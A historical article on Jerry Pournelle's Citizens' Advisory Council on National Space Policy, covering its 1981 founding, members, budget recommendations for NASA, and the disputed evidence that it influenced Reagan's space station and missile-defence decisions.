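# Jerry Pournelle and the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy

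## How the Council was formed and who belonged to it, 1980–1981

The Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy was a private American group with no government status that wrote reports on space and missile defence for President Ronald Reagan's White House. The science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle chaired it from its first meeting, in January 1981. Its members included aerospace managers, former astronauts, physicists, novelists and a few computer scientists, among them John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. The Council is known mainly because some of its members later claimed that it helped bring about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US missile-defence research programme that followed Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983.

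### Pournelle and the L5 Society

Pournelle worked in the defence industry before he turned to space policy. He served as an artillery officer in the Korean War, then took degrees in psychology, statistics, engineering and political science, two of them doctorates, according to his biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Memorial Board* page. He then worked in aerospace, where he was general editor of Project 75, a wide-ranging study of missile technology. With the strategist Stefan Possony he wrote *The Strategy of Technology*, a book on technological competition with the Soviet Union. The historian Patrick McCray writes in *The Right(wing) Stuff* (2013) that Pournelle contributed to Reagan's speeches while Reagan was governor of California. By 1980 Pournelle was best known for his novels, several of them written with Larry Niven. He also became known for "Chaos Manor", a column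 that ran for more than twenty years in the computer magazine *Byte* and described his own experiences with hardware and software.

Carolyn and Keith Henson founded the L5 Society, one of the Council's two sponsors, in Tucson, Arizona, in 1975. Its purpose was to promote the large free-floating space settlements that the physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit where a station would keep a steady position relative to both the Earth and the Moon. The society never had more than about 10,000 members, many of them in regions that depended on aerospace and defence work.

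The L5 Society was in part an answer to *The Limits to Growth* (1972). That study, by researchers working for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business people, warned that growing population and industry would exhaust the planet's resources. According to the historian Peter Westwick, whose account is summarised in The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*, the society's members agreed that the Earth's resources were finite but denied that people had to live on those alone. They argued that the Moon and the asteroids could supply raw materials, and that crews in orbit could assemble large solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth. Pournelle made his own case against the Club of Rome in *A Step Farther Out* (1979).

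Cost was the weak point. Pournelle (1980), in a policy paper he circulated in November 1980, put the cost of NASA's standard plan at about $100 billion for the first power station, which would produce about as much power as the Grand Coulee Dam, and $11 billion for the second. Only a government could raise the first sum, so a movement that often spoke of private enterprise depended on political allies in Washington.

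Similar reasoning drew some members towards missile defence. American nuclear strategy rested on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can gain by striking first because the other would still have enough weapons to destroy it in return. But this leaves both populations exposed, and the balance becomes unstable if either side doubts that its own missiles would survive an attack. American strategists had such doubts by the late 1970s, when the US had lost its large 1960s lead in missiles. In May 1976 Keith Henson pointed out in the society's magazine, *L5 News*, that solar power satellites could also power lasers for shooting down missiles. He wrote that he raised the subject "with considerable reluctance", and some readers objected to any weapons in space. By June 1979 he had dropped his doubts and was arguing that military money could pay for the tools of space construction. Members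 continued to disagree, but McCray describes the society drifting steadily to the right, with Pournelle among its most voluble leaders by 1980.

### Reagan's election and the January meeting

Reagan gave space advocates little indication of his plans for space during the campaign. Michaud (1986) records in *Organizing for Politics*, a chapter of his history of the pro-space movement, that they failed to get a strong space plank into either party's platform and that Reagan's staff reportedly declined an invitation to a candidates' debate on space. His victory still mattered to them because the Ford and Carter administrations had been unwilling to back major new projects, and a new staff might be more willing. Conservatives had also begun to see space as military high ground, a field for private enterprise and a place where the United States could beat the Soviet Union. The Space Shuttle was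 due to make its first flight in April 1981, and NASA had no approved project to follow it.

Advocates also feared that an administration intent on cutting spending might start with NASA, and it did. *Space, The Crucial Frontier* (Gluckman, 1981), the *L5 News* report on the Council's first meeting, says that the new president's first budget proposals cut about $600 million from the agency and left almost no room for new projects.

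After the election, leading figures in the L5 Society and the American Astronautical Society, an association of space professionals, planned a meeting in the Los Angeles area for January. Pournelle, who had been asking for a group of this kind since the autumn, was the local coordinator. He invited selected people to a "workshop" at Niven's house in the suburb of Tarzana, where they met from Friday 30 January 1981, ten days after Reagan's inauguration, to Sunday 1 February. Neither of the two expected chairmen could come, so Pournelle took the chair, and he still held it when Michaud wrote five years later.

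Pournelle later gave an earlier starting date for the Council, November 1980, and said it began as a group that prepared many of the space papers for Reagan's transition team, the staff who plan for a new administration between the election and the inauguration. A letter from that month supports part of this account. On 18 November, two weeks after the vote, Pournelle sent his paper on civilian space policy to Francis X. Kane, director of plans at the aerospace company TRW. He hoped Kane would pass it to General Bernard Schriever, who had run the Air Force's missile programme in the 1950s, and possibly to Reagan. Pournelle had telephoned colleagues across the country and questioned dozens of specialists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's centre for planetary missions in California, and he reported a surprising degree of agreement among them. They wanted a crewed industrial base in orbit,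 a probe to Halley's comet and money to study solar power satellites. The Council's January plan included all three, with the same $20 million for the comet probe in the fiscal year 1982 budget.

However, the same letter suggests that the Council was not founded in November. In it, Pournelle called the consensus unofficial, offered to brief the new administration, and admitted that an invitation was "not exactly likely". He also asked for a standing advisory group, which he would hardly have done if he already ran one. The official NASA Transition Team, led by former NASA deputy head George M. Low, was a separate body and submitted its own report. Papers from Pournelle's circle may have reached Low's team or another part of the transition, but the letter is evidence only that he tried. November 1980 is a fair date for the ideas and the network of people behind them, but the Council as a named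 body with a chairman dates from the weekend at Niven's house, where, as Gluckman reported, the participants chose its name.

Pournelle's model for the Council was a week-long study he had taken part in during the summer of 1980 at Pajaro Dunes, near Santa Cruz, California. NASA paid engineers, scientists and writers to think about missions 25 to 50 years ahead, and Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, joined them for the last two days. The University of Santa Clara handled the money and the secretarial work, and some participants earned $183 a day. In his November paper, Pournelle proposed to make the group permanent, have it meet and see the head of NASA every six months, and fill it largely with people who did not want jobs at the agency. He wanted "science fiction dreamers" in it as well as engineers. The Council had much the same mixture of people, but it paid no fee, had no regular appointment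 with the head of NASA, and addressed itself to the president instead of the agency.

### Members and attendance

Aerospace managers gave the Council much of its technical authority. George Merrick and Chuck Gould held senior posts in North American's space business, and Gordon Woodcock managed Boeing's study of a "space operations center", a crewed base in low orbit. The Council went on to recommend such a base. Its engineers were unusually well informed about the project, and several of them worked for companies that stood to build it.

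Former astronauts gave the group public standing. Gerald Carr held the American record for time spent in space, and Walter Schirra and Gordon Cooper had been among the country's first seven astronauts. Thomas Paine had headed NASA at the time of the first Moon landing. The physicists included Freeman Dyson and Lowell Wood; Wood worked on new weapons at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. Besides Pournelle and Niven, the novelists were Robert Heinlein and Poul Anderson. Other members included the lawyer Arthur Dula, the rocket entrepreneur Gary Hudson, the von Braun rocket team veteran Konrad Dannenberg, and Bjo Trimble, known for organising letter campaigns by *Star Trek* fans. L5 Society members were over-represented, Michaud observes, and by no means all members were conservatives.

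The sources are less clear about which of these people were at Niven's house. Gluckman wrote of "some thirty" participants, while a notice in the previous month's *L5 News* gives 35. According to The Space Review, Westwick distinguishes a membership of about 50 from the 30 who met that weekend. Michaud lists 29 members of the Council at the time of the first meeting. Gluckman's article and its photograph captions name 19 people, 13 of whom are on Michaud's list, as is the photographer, Randall Clamons. The *L5 News* coverage does not place Michaud's other 15 at the house. They include Heinlein, Paine, Schirra, Cooper, Dyson, the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the engineer K. Eric Drexler, later known for his writing on nanotechnology.

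Michaud's list of 29 names is most likely a roster of members, some of whom stayed away or worked by post, rather than a record of attendance. It includes Heinlein, two of the original seven astronauts, and a former head of NASA, none of whom Gluckman mentions. Gluckman was writing for a society that wanted attention and made a point of naming "notables", so he would probably have mentioned them if they had been in the room. The only person he introduced as a former astronaut was Carr. Michaud's notes for this passage cite the Council's own report, which the L5 Society published that spring, and he most likely took his list from the members named there. His 29 names and the six that only Gluckman gives add up to 35, the figure in the March notice, but that total doesn't settle whether the list records membership or attendance.

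Pournelle knew Minsky's work and had good reason to invite him. Minsky and McCarthy had founded what became MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1959, and Minsky built some of the first mechanical hands with a sense of touch, according to a biography by the National Space Society, which the L5 Society became after a merger. Minsky had also been at Pajaro Dunes. In the technical appendix to his November paper, Pournelle wrote that "waldoes", remotely controlled machines, would let a few people do a great deal of work in orbit or on the Moon. He complained that the machines' hands had not improved in thirty years, and named Minsky and McCarthy as the best experts on the problem.

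Minsky probably accepted and became a member, though he may well have missed the first meeting. His name is on Michaud's list, and the National Space Society's obituary, *NSS Pays Tribute to Late NSS Governor Dr. Marvin Minsky*, counts the Council of 1981 among the projects he took part in. The obituary appeared 35 years later and may rest on the same printed roster, so it adds little independent support. It credits him with no particular contribution, and no surviving record shows anything he wrote or said for the Council in 1981.

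The evidence for McCarthy is much stronger. Gluckman names him among those present, and his computer files at Stanford University, where he then worked, contain a copy of Pournelle's letter to Kane dated three days after the letter itself. The files also contain some of his work for the Council. *Comments on LLW draft on "Advanced Space Transportation"* (1981) is a note of 9 February, eight days after the meeting ended, on a draft by someone with the initials of Lowell L. Wood. McCarthy begins by asking "Jerry" how much technical knowledge the proposals could require of readers.

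McCarthy wanted the draft to explain why reaching orbit costs so much. The answer lies in two quantities. Specific impulse, which engineers give in seconds, measures how much push an engine gets from each unit of propellant, and the mass ratio compares the weight of a rocket at launch with the weight that arrives. The two are linked exponentially:

mass ratio = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

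Exhaust speed is proportional to specific impulse, so an engine with twice the specific impulse needs only the square root of the original mass ratio for the same journey, for example 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. The Shuttle's engines reached a specific impulse of 450 seconds, close to the limit for chemical fuel. By McCarthy's figures, engines at that level required launching at least 20 tons for every ton put in low orbit, and the Shuttle's actual ratio was about 100 to 1. He concluded that the country should either develop engines with a higher specific impulse or avoid rockets as far as possible. Bulk cargo can withstand much greater acceleration than people, so it might travel separately by a cheaper system.

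He also gave political advice. He thought the draft should point out that NERVA, a rocket engine heated by a nuclear reactor, would meet less opposition than Orion, a proposed spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. He suggested playing down a new idea for a tower until its inventors had published it and critics had commented. He offered to write some paragraphs himself and included several in the note, with gaps for the NERVA and Orion figures.

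Later that year Pournelle asked McCarthy for an article for *L5 News*. McCarthy's notes for it, *One way space missions* (1981), apply the same arithmetic to exploration. A crew that must come home has to carry fuel for the return, and more fuel to lift that fuel. Astronauts who agreed to stay on the Moon or Mars for years, or for life, with regular supplies from Earth, could do far more for the same money. McCarthy wondered whether the "Citizens' Space Council" might "risk its prestige" by proposing this first, or whether it would be better "for them" to support it once someone else had. The wording suggests that he thought of the Council more as Pournelle's enterprise than his own. His surviving work for it from 1981 is about rockets, not artificial intelligence.

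Later membership lists include another computer scientist, Danny Hillis, who went on to design the Connection Machine, an early computer with thousands of parallel processors. He is on neither Gluckman's list nor Michaud's. The Council's membership changed from meeting to meeting, so he may have joined later, but there is no evidence that he belonged in 1981 and no record of what he contributed.

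### Method, money and rivals

Members joined at the chairman's invitation and spoke for themselves, not for their employers or societies. At the first meeting they set themselves two tasks. The first was an "insurance policy", a modest programme for the coming fiscal year that the Reagan administration could accept and that would keep the main options in space open. The second was a plan for the next twenty years. Small groups wrote particular parts of the text. They could not finish in a weekend, and Gluckman reported that participants were still "firing draft proposals back and forth across the country" when his article went to press. McCarthy's note on the transport draft dates from this stage. Some of these exchanges may have been by computer, since Pournelle had suggested in November that an advisory group could keep in touch all year over the ARPA net, the forerunner of the internet,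 at very little cost.

Niven kept costs down by providing the house. The L5 Society and the Vaughn Foundation gave grants, and members contributed their own money. The Council therefore needed no government sponsor, but it was not independent of the outlook of the L5 Society, which also supplied many of its members and published the results.

Dozens of other groups were trying to influence space policy at the time. Michaud writes in *Reaching for the High Frontier* that their number grew extraordinarily between 1978 and 1982. Most had little to offer a politician. Campaign for Space, which raised money for sympathetic candidates, gave twelve of them a total of about $2,000 in 1982. The National Coordinating Committee on Space and the Space Coalition both tried to bring the groups together, but Michaud judges that the Council seems to have influenced policy more than either.

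Michaud puts this down partly to the Council's form. A coalition needs wording that all its member organisations can sign, whereas the Council only had to satisfy individuals who already held broadly similar views. It had therefore sent its first recommendations to Reagan by March 1981, while the National Coordinating Committee took until September to agree on a much vaguer statement. The Council's views also suited the new administration. Most space advocates focused on Congress, but the Council went to the White House, where presidents and their staff make the major decisions on space. Michaud gives most weight to personal connections, because several members seem to have known senior people in the administration, which few other space groups could claim.

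The Space Coalition is a low bar for comparison, since by Michaud's own account it never really began operating. Some of the Council's advantages also had drawbacks. Pournelle picked the members, which gave him a large influence over the conclusions, and agreement among thirty of his guests was weaker evidence of what space experts thought than agreement among rival organisations would have been. But the Council's form does seem to have made a difference, because some of the same people took part in both groups. Robert Salisbury, the chairman of the Space Coalition, spent that weekend at Niven's house working on the Council's report.

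## What the first report recommended, 1981

The Council issued its first recommendations in two versions, both called *Space: The Crucial Frontier*. The short version, the American Astronautical Society and L5 Society's *Statement on Proposed FY 82 NASA Budget* (1981), is five pages long and mainly covers the coming year. McCarthy's copy dates from 4 February, three days after the meeting ended. The L5 Society published the longer version that spring, with goals for the rest of the century.

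### The case for acting in 1981

The February statement begins with the L5 Society's familiar answer to *The Limits to Growth*, that space could supply what the Earth lacked. The Council also warned that other countries would claim those resources if the Americans did not. It linked economic growth to peace because people in poor countries could now see how the rich lived and wanted the same, while hearing that the Earth had little left to give them. The Council expected this to make the world less stable, so it counted economic growth abroad as an American interest as well as a moral good.

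Space projects take years to prepare, so decisions made in 1981 would determine what the country could do in 1988. If the government dropped a capability, it could recover it later only through "costly and wasteful crash programs". The Council argued that because nobody knew which capabilities would matter most, the government should spend small sums to keep several of them possible. Refusing, it said, would risk the nation's survival to save a tiny fraction of the federal budget.

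This is an argument for insurance, and like most such arguments it can justify a first payment on almost anything. The Council did not estimate how likely any of its projects was to prove decisive, so a budget official could not use the argument to choose between a space station and, for example, fusion research. The deadline also did not apply equally to all the projects. A mission to Halley's Comet had to be ready for its return in 1986, but missions to the Moon and the asteroids could still be flown in the 1990s. For those projects, the Council's case rested on its prediction that delay would be expensive.

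### The insurance plan

The Council asked for four additions to the NASA budget that the outgoing Carter administration had prepared for fiscal year 1982.

| Project | First-year cost | Total cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO Base One, a crewed station in low Earth orbit | $5 million | $4 billion | 1988 |
| Halley's Comet flyby | $20 million | $600 million | 1986–87 |
| Solar power satellites (research only in the first year) | $30 million | up to $200 billion | 1990–2000 |
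| Asteroid or lunar polar mission | $50 million | under $300 million | 1984 |
| All four | $105 million | about $205 billion | |

Solar power satellites make up about 98% of the total, but the Council did not ask the government to build them. It did "NOT recommend that all of these systems be constructed", only that they remain possible. It treated the engineering of the satellites as settled, based on earlier studies. But it thought no one could yet say whether they would supply electricity to the Earth at a competitive price, so it declined to make them a national goal. Most of the $30 million would go to technology studies that other space programmes could use, so the Council regarded the money as largely recoverable even if no satellite flew.

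The research also had to settle a disagreement about how to build the satellites. NASA's standard plan, as Pournelle had described it in his November paper, called for about $25 billion of research and development, then $50–60 billion for a fleet of heavy rockets to lift the parts from Earth. David Criswell, a lunar scientist and Council member, proposed going to the Moon first with the Shuttle and building the satellites mostly from lunar material. His plan was riskier but did not need the fleet. On Pournelle's figures for the standard plan, the Council's $200 billion would have bought about ten satellites.

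Gluckman reported that both camps needed a base in low orbit as a staging post, which helps to explain why the station headed the list although it had the smallest first-year cost. The Council took the design from existing plans for a "space operations center". It described the base as an industrial park where private companies could work, and the members wrote, "We might get filthy rich from it." The modular design would let allies take part.

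The weekend's discussion seems to have made Pournelle's proposals more cautious. In November he had wanted $50 million a year for solar power satellites, and the Council asked for $30 million. He had also written that a crew could be aboard the base by the summer of 1984 "without wasteful crash programs", and had passed on a suggestion that George Bush, the incoming vice-president, might inspect it that autumn, when the next presidential election was due. The Council concluded that putting major parts in orbit by the autumn of 1984 was possible but risky and would need an immediate crash programme, and it scheduled the working base for 1988 instead. This correction most likely came from the managers and engineers at Niven's house, who knew the station plans well.

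The asteroid or lunar mission took nearly half of the first-year money because it was the only new project that could start and finish before 1985. A spacecraft in polar orbit around the Moon could survey the whole surface. The Apollo missions had covered about 20% of it. The spacecraft could also look for the ice that theory predicted in the permanently cold polar regions. Much of the equipment would suit either destination, so NASA could begin work and choose between them some months later.

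### Industry before science

The spring report set three longer-term goals, which Michaud quotes. The industrial park in low orbit was to be partly working by the autumn of 1988. The country was to develop the technology for building large structures in high orbit, chiefly for communications and solar power. A lunar base was to be running before the end of the century, to supply raw materials. Gluckman's summary, written before all the drafts were final, was a little less firm. It gave 1990 as the date for a permanent crewed presence in space and included only the "capability" to establish a lunar base by 2000.

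The Council ranked science below all of this. It wanted space missions to serve the development of technology, and wanted those that advanced the national goals to have priority. It justified even the comet flyby, the most scientific item in the insurance plan, mainly on grounds of prestige. The Council called the flyby the only contest with the Soviet Union whose date was fixed in advance, and expected spectacular pictures. Pournelle's letter of November gives another reason for including it. The engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who built uncrewed probes and usually competed with the orbital base's supporters for the same budget, would support the base if they got their comet mission.

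"How to Save Civilization and Make a Little Money", a paper by one of the Council's committees, argued that the most important goal was for space to pay for itself. Pournelle had said in November that he knew of no single product made in orbit that could earn enough to cover both its own manufacture and the running of a station. But he knew of at least a dozen that would make a profit if the station already existed and each company paid only its own costs. The government should therefore build the base, as it had once built roads to the frontier, and leave the factories to private firms. The Council also wanted incentives for companies to develop new processes and products. It expected the government to recover its money through taxes and a stronger economy. Gluckman cited Comsat, the satellite communications company formed in 1962, as a public investment that had more than paid for itself.

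By this reasoning, the industries would be profitable only because taxpayers had already paid the largest cost. That can still be a sound use of public money, as with a harbour or a road, but only if there are enough customers. Comsat sold a service people already wanted, whereas the Council's industrial park was for products that, by Pournelle's own account, nobody could yet make in space at a profit.

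### Weapons and robots

The February statement discusses missile defence in one sentence: "Space based beam weapons may develop into reliable missile defenses." Beam weapons, such as lasers, destroy a target with concentrated energy. The paragraph containing that sentence makes up about 3% of the text. In it the Council admitted that "no one is certain" that decisive weapons could be put in space, but added that no reasonable person could be certain of the opposite. It concluded only that the country must keep the option to compete.

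The spring report repeated the sentence on beam weapons but changed its admission of doubt. The passage Michaud quotes reads "Many experts believe" that decisive weapons can be deployed in space. The Council had earlier called the matter uncertain and now cited experts on one side of it, though no new test or discovery in between explained the change.

None of the $105 million was for weapons, but the Council expected routine work in orbit to teach Americans how to build whatever military systems they later needed. It also wanted to end what it called the artificial division between military and civilian space programmes. Pournelle had been more direct in November, when he pointed out that the base would pass over the Soviet Union every two hours and could gather intelligence while it made money, as Soviet fishing trawlers did.

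The Council mentioned artificial intelligence only once in its February statement, in an argument for sending people into space. It wrote that nobody could know which capabilities would prove decisive, so nobody could design robots or artificial intelligence systems for them in advance. It concluded, "The only truly versatile space system is man." McCarthy did not address this argument in his note on the transport draft, written a few days later.

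The passage was a fair description of the robots of 1981, because engineers built each machine for a known task. But the conclusion left out a possibility that Pournelle himself had raised. Someone operating one of his remotely controlled "waldoes" could respond to the unexpected without being in orbit, yet the insurance plan contained no money for them. The Council also did not apply its rule to exploration. It wanted uncrewed missions to continue, and at least two of its four projects were uncrewed.

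### What became of the proposals

The Council's proposed insurance policy failed as a plan for fiscal year 1982. Reagan's first proposals cut about $600 million from NASA's budget, nearly six times what the Council had asked the government to add.

The comet mission was the only opportunity that could not be postponed. Soviet, European and Japanese spacecraft flew past Halley in March 1986, but NASA sent none. The lunar survey did not happen until the 1990s. Clementine, a joint mission of NASA and the Pentagon's missile-defence office, mapped the Moon from polar orbit in 1994, and NASA's Lunar Prospector found signs of polar ice in 1998. Lunar Prospector cost about $63 million, against the Council's 1981 estimate of just under $300 million, so delaying the survey did not make it more expensive.

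Solar power satellites lost their official support. The Department of Energy's study programme ended with a favourable meeting, according to *Press Misinterprets NRC Report on SPS* in L5 News, but the department asked for no money to continue. In July 1981 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, released a summary of its own review. The *Washington Post* headline was "$3 Trillion Space Power Plant Opposed", and *Science* reported that the review had called the research premature. According to L5 News, the press had misread the review, though the magazine belonged to a society founded partly to promote the satellites. The $3 trillion in the headline was fifteen times the Council's figure, and probably referred to a much larger fleet.

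The lunar base remained a proposal. In 1985 Reagan appointed a National Commission on Space, chaired by Thomas Paine, a former NASA head on the Council's roster. In April 1986, NZPA-AP's *Long-range space projects revealed* described a draft of the commission's report, which proposed a $700 billion programme that would put settlements on the Moon in 30 years, well after the Council's date. President George H. W. Bush called for a return to the Moon in 1989, and the Synthesis Group's *America at the Threshold* (1991) offered the government ways to do it, but no one had gone back by 2000.

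The Council's views on private enterprise fared better. Michaud notes that making space profitable became a central theme of Reagan's space policy. A NASA official explained in a talk printed in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 5 Num 1* that the agency had responded to that policy by setting up a task force on encouraging free enterprise in space. *Pioneering the Space Frontier*, the Paine commission's text as reproduced by the National Space Society, also favoured a larger private role. But others had wanted this too. Campaign for Space had called in 1980 for factories in orbit and for tax and regulatory changes to help business, and Reagan already favoured private enterprise.

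The space station is the Council's best claim to a success. In his State of the Union address of January 1984, Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed station within a decade. Pournelle said the speech used language from the Council's report, and Michaud compared the texts and found some similarities. These are weak evidence of influence because, as Michaud also observes, much of the report's language was common among space advocates, and a speechwriter could have picked it up from others. It is disputed whether Reagan saw the report.

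The station also had stronger backers. NASA and the aerospace companies had drawn up plans for one before the Council met, and a permanent station had long been the expected next step after the Shuttle. James Beggs, whom Reagan appointed to head NASA in 1981, made it his main goal and set up a task force for it in May 1982. The decision then went through the government's usual channels. A folder list in the Reagan Library's *Space Station* (1983) includes a four-page memo to the president from his science adviser, George Keyworth, dated 29 November 1983, along with draft presidential directives and a paper for a breakfast meeting that August. Outside groups also campaigned for the station. Late in 1983, Campaign for Space sent out a "Space Station Alert" asking supporters to telephone the White House.

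NASA already wanted a space station, and Reagan would very probably have approved one even if the Council had never met. The Council may have helped by telling a new and cost-conscious administration, in its first weeks, that astronauts and industry managers wanted a station and that it could serve private business, but it had no control over the result. The Council had wanted the station partly to show that America had not abandoned space to the Soviet Union. The first module was built in Russia and did not reach orbit until November 1998, ten years after the Council's date.

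## Reagan's missile defence speech and the dispute over the Council's influence

Reagan proposed the research that became the SDI at the end of a televised speech on 23 March 1983, after defending his military budget and describing the growth of Soviet forces. He asked what it would mean if the United States could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached its soil or that of its allies, so that Americans no longer had to rely on the threat of retaliation. He called on the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete", and he ordered a long-term research programme, warning that the work would probably take decades. This part of the speech did not mention lasers, satellites or space. Journalists and politicians came up with the nickname "Star Wars".

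The proposal went against established policy. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep their defences very small so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The main technical study came only after the speech. In an article that the Reagan Library released in 2025, the physicist Jastrow described a briefing at which Keyworth, the science adviser, said that some fifty specialists had worked on the problem for more than five months. Reagan had not waited for their findings, so it is at least possible that outside advocates had swayed him.

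Several people have given the Council some of the credit. They often treat four claims as one: that its reports reached the White House, that Reagan read them, that his speeches borrowed their words, and that they changed his policy. The evidence is good for the first claim and weaker for each one after it.

### What reached the White House

At least some of the Council's papers reached the White House. Michaud records that Pournelle had a letter from Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, acknowledging receipt, and letters from Keyworth and Reagan complimenting the Council on its work. Michaud does not date the letters, but the men's terms in office narrow the range. Keyworth became science adviser only in mid-1981. McFarlane was deputy from January 1982 to October 1983, so he wrote well after the first report came out and may have been acknowledging the report of August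 1983, which appeared five months after the speech.

In one letter Keyworth regretted that he could not attend a Council meeting and said he had asked Lowell Wood to represent him. Keyworth evidently knew of the Council and thought it deserved a courteous answer. But Wood was already a member, so sending him took Keyworth little effort.

A compliment from the White House did not mean much. In December 1982 the businessman Klaus Heiss wrote to William Clark, by then the national security adviser, offering to pay for a Space Shuttle orbiter with private money. Clark replied, commending Heiss for "pioneer efforts" and urging him to keep up the good work. In a memo in the same Reagan Library file, *OS Outer Space (112000-129999)*, a member of Clark's staff recommended the reply to him and called it "non-committal". Heiss had met Clark in person that month.

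The Council still got a better response than most people who wrote to Reagan about space. In October 1981 a man in Ohio warned him that the Soviet Union might use orbiting lasers against American missiles and satellites. According to the Reagan Library's *OS Outer Space (052000-082999)* (2021), the White House sent his letter to NASA, where an official replied two months later but declined to discuss the military part.

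There are two accounts of how the first report reached the Reagan administration. The L5 Society claimed that Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, had read it and that a copy had been placed on the president's desk. Allen held the post until January 1982, when Clark replaced him, so the dates fit. Pournelle said that someone carried a copy to Clark's office "within hours". In early 1981, however, Clark worked at the State Department, where he became deputy secretary that February. He was an old colleague of Reagan's from California and could still have passed the report on. Pournelle may have remembered Clark by his later job, or confused the first report with a later one.

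### Whether Reagan read the reports

In a blog passage reposted by a forum user called Manjushri, Pournelle wrote that "the president read the full reports" and that they "strongly recommended Strategic Defense". He did not explain how he knew what Reagan had read. His description does not fit the first report, from 1981, in which the Council wrote only that beam weapons "may develop" into reliable defences. The Council called for immediate deployment in its August 1983 report, which came too late to affect the speech. Pournelle may have been thinking of a paper written between the two, but Michaud describes only those two reports. Pournelle was writing many years later and also placed the Council's first weekend meeting before the inauguration, so he seems to have merged several events.

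Victor Reis, who had been Keyworth's assistant director for space, disagreed. He told Michaud that the Council's reports did not reach the president and had little effect on policy. Reis was well placed to know what passed through Keyworth's office, but less so to know what Allen did in the spring of 1981, before Keyworth took up his job. McCray points out that former officials also had an obvious reason to resist the idea that novelists and futurists had influenced them.

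The archives have not settled the dispute over the Council's influence. The Reagan Library's *Keyworth, George A. II*, a list of the science adviser's files that was last revised in April 2025, includes eleven folders on Daniel Graham's organisation High Frontier and ten on the physicist Edward Teller. No subject folder is named after Pournelle or the Council. This suggests that Keyworth's staff did not treat the Council as a major correspondent, though a letter from Pournelle could well be in one of the miscellaneous folders under "P", which are still closed to researchers. Reagan may have seen a Council report or a summary of one, but only Pournelle and his allies are known to have said so.

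### Shared wording

Pournelle wrote that the 1983 speech "included several phrases from the Council reports", but he did not identify them in that passage. The speech's best-remembered phrase is "impotent and obsolete". The Space Review points to similar language in J. Peter Vajk's 1978 book on space settlement, *Doomsday Has Been Canceled*, and in "Zeus in Orbit", a 1981 article in the magazine *Omni* by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Vajk attended the Council's first meeting.

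| Text | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Vajk, 1978 | "would render ICBMs totally obsolete" | lasers in space |
| The Council, 1981 | "may develop into reliable missile defenses" | beam weapons in space |
| Benford, 1981 | "make the MX obsolete" | particle beams |
| Reagan, March 1983 | "impotent and obsolete" | a defence of no stated kind |

The Council's line is the least like Reagan's, as it contains the idea of missile defence but none of his distinctive words. Vajk and Benford share one word with the speech, "obsolete", which is the ordinary word for a weapon overtaken by a newer one. They applied it to particular missiles, whereas Reagan applied it to nuclear weapons in general.

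A match of this kind is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that it would be unlikely without borrowing. Suppose that half of all writers on missile defence would have used "obsolete" without prompting. Then, even if a borrower were certain to copy the word, finding it in the speech would at most double the odds that Reagan's drafters had taken it from an earlier text. Many earlier texts could have been the source. In February 1982 the literary scholar Franklin (1982) was already telling newspaper readers that the military was planning orbiting battle stations with energy-beam cannons. The Space Review concludes that the writers were drawing on a common vocabulary, even if none of them copied another.

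The origin of another line in the speech is much better documented. On 11 February 1983 Reagan met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Participants later recalled that the Chiefs said it would be better to protect the American people than to avenge them, and that Reagan liked the words and asked the Chiefs not to lose them. Six weeks later he asked on television whether it would not be better "to save lives than avenge them", a line McCray quotes in *This is grim death*. The contrast between saving and avenging is unusual, the occasion is known, and witnesses remembered Reagan's reaction. No comparable evidence connects him with a sentence by the Council.

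Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address, in which Michaud saw some similarities to the Council's text, is no better as evidence of the Council's influence. Reagan gave it on 25 January, not on the 23rd as Michaud says. He called space "our next frontier" and compared it to the oceans that had carried clipper ships and Yankee traders. The Council had put "frontier" in the title of its report and invoked Columbus, but Americans had talked about space in these terms since at least the Kennedy years. The passage also has no bearing on the SDI, because it is about the space station and came ten months after the missile-defence speech. Keyworth's folder on the address might show where the wording came from, but it is closed too.

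### Where the policy came from

Reagan was interested in missile defence before the Council existed. In 1979 he visited the underground headquarters of the North American air defence command, where officers told him they could track an incoming missile but not stop it. The Republican platform of 1980 called for work on a missile defence. *Remembering Reagan and SDI* (Schmitt, 2008) describes a conversation in December 1980 between Reagan, then president-elect, and Harrison Schmitt, then a senator for New Mexico. Reagan said that building ever more weapons could not keep the peace indefinitely, and asked whether Teller's idea of destroying missiles with lasers in space was feasible. Schmitt answered that it seemed to be, but would need a great deal of development.

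This account relies on one man's memory after 28 years, but the historian Peter Westwick accepted its main point. In his reply to Schmitt, Westwick (2008) wrote that by 1980 Reagan had probably learned of new ideas for missile defence from several sources. If so, the Council could have encouraged him in 1981 but could not have given him the idea.

Schmitt's account also shows that Freeman Dyson, a future member of the Council, may have had some influence before it was founded. Schmitt had become interested in the subject in 1979, and that November he read a *New Yorker* article by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Moynihan cited arguments by Dyson and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov for replacing mutual assured destruction with mutual protection. Schmitt and Moynihan then arranged a discussion on the Senate floor, but no one else came. Schmitt thought that reports of this attempt might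 have led Reagan to call him, which Reagan did some weeks before the Council first met.

Other advocates had better access to Reagan than the Council did. Teller had briefed him on missile defence at the Livermore laboratory in 1967, and Keyworth was Teller's protégé, but Westwick found that Teller lacked personal access to the president until September 1982, which frustrated him. Graham, a retired general, founded High Frontier in 1981 with money from conservative donors, and members of its panel, including friends of Reagan, met the president in January 1982. The Joint Chiefs had the most direct access, since advising him on strategy was their job. After they met him in February 1983, McFarlane and a few other officials drafted the missile-defence passage in secret. Keyworth joined them only in the last few days.

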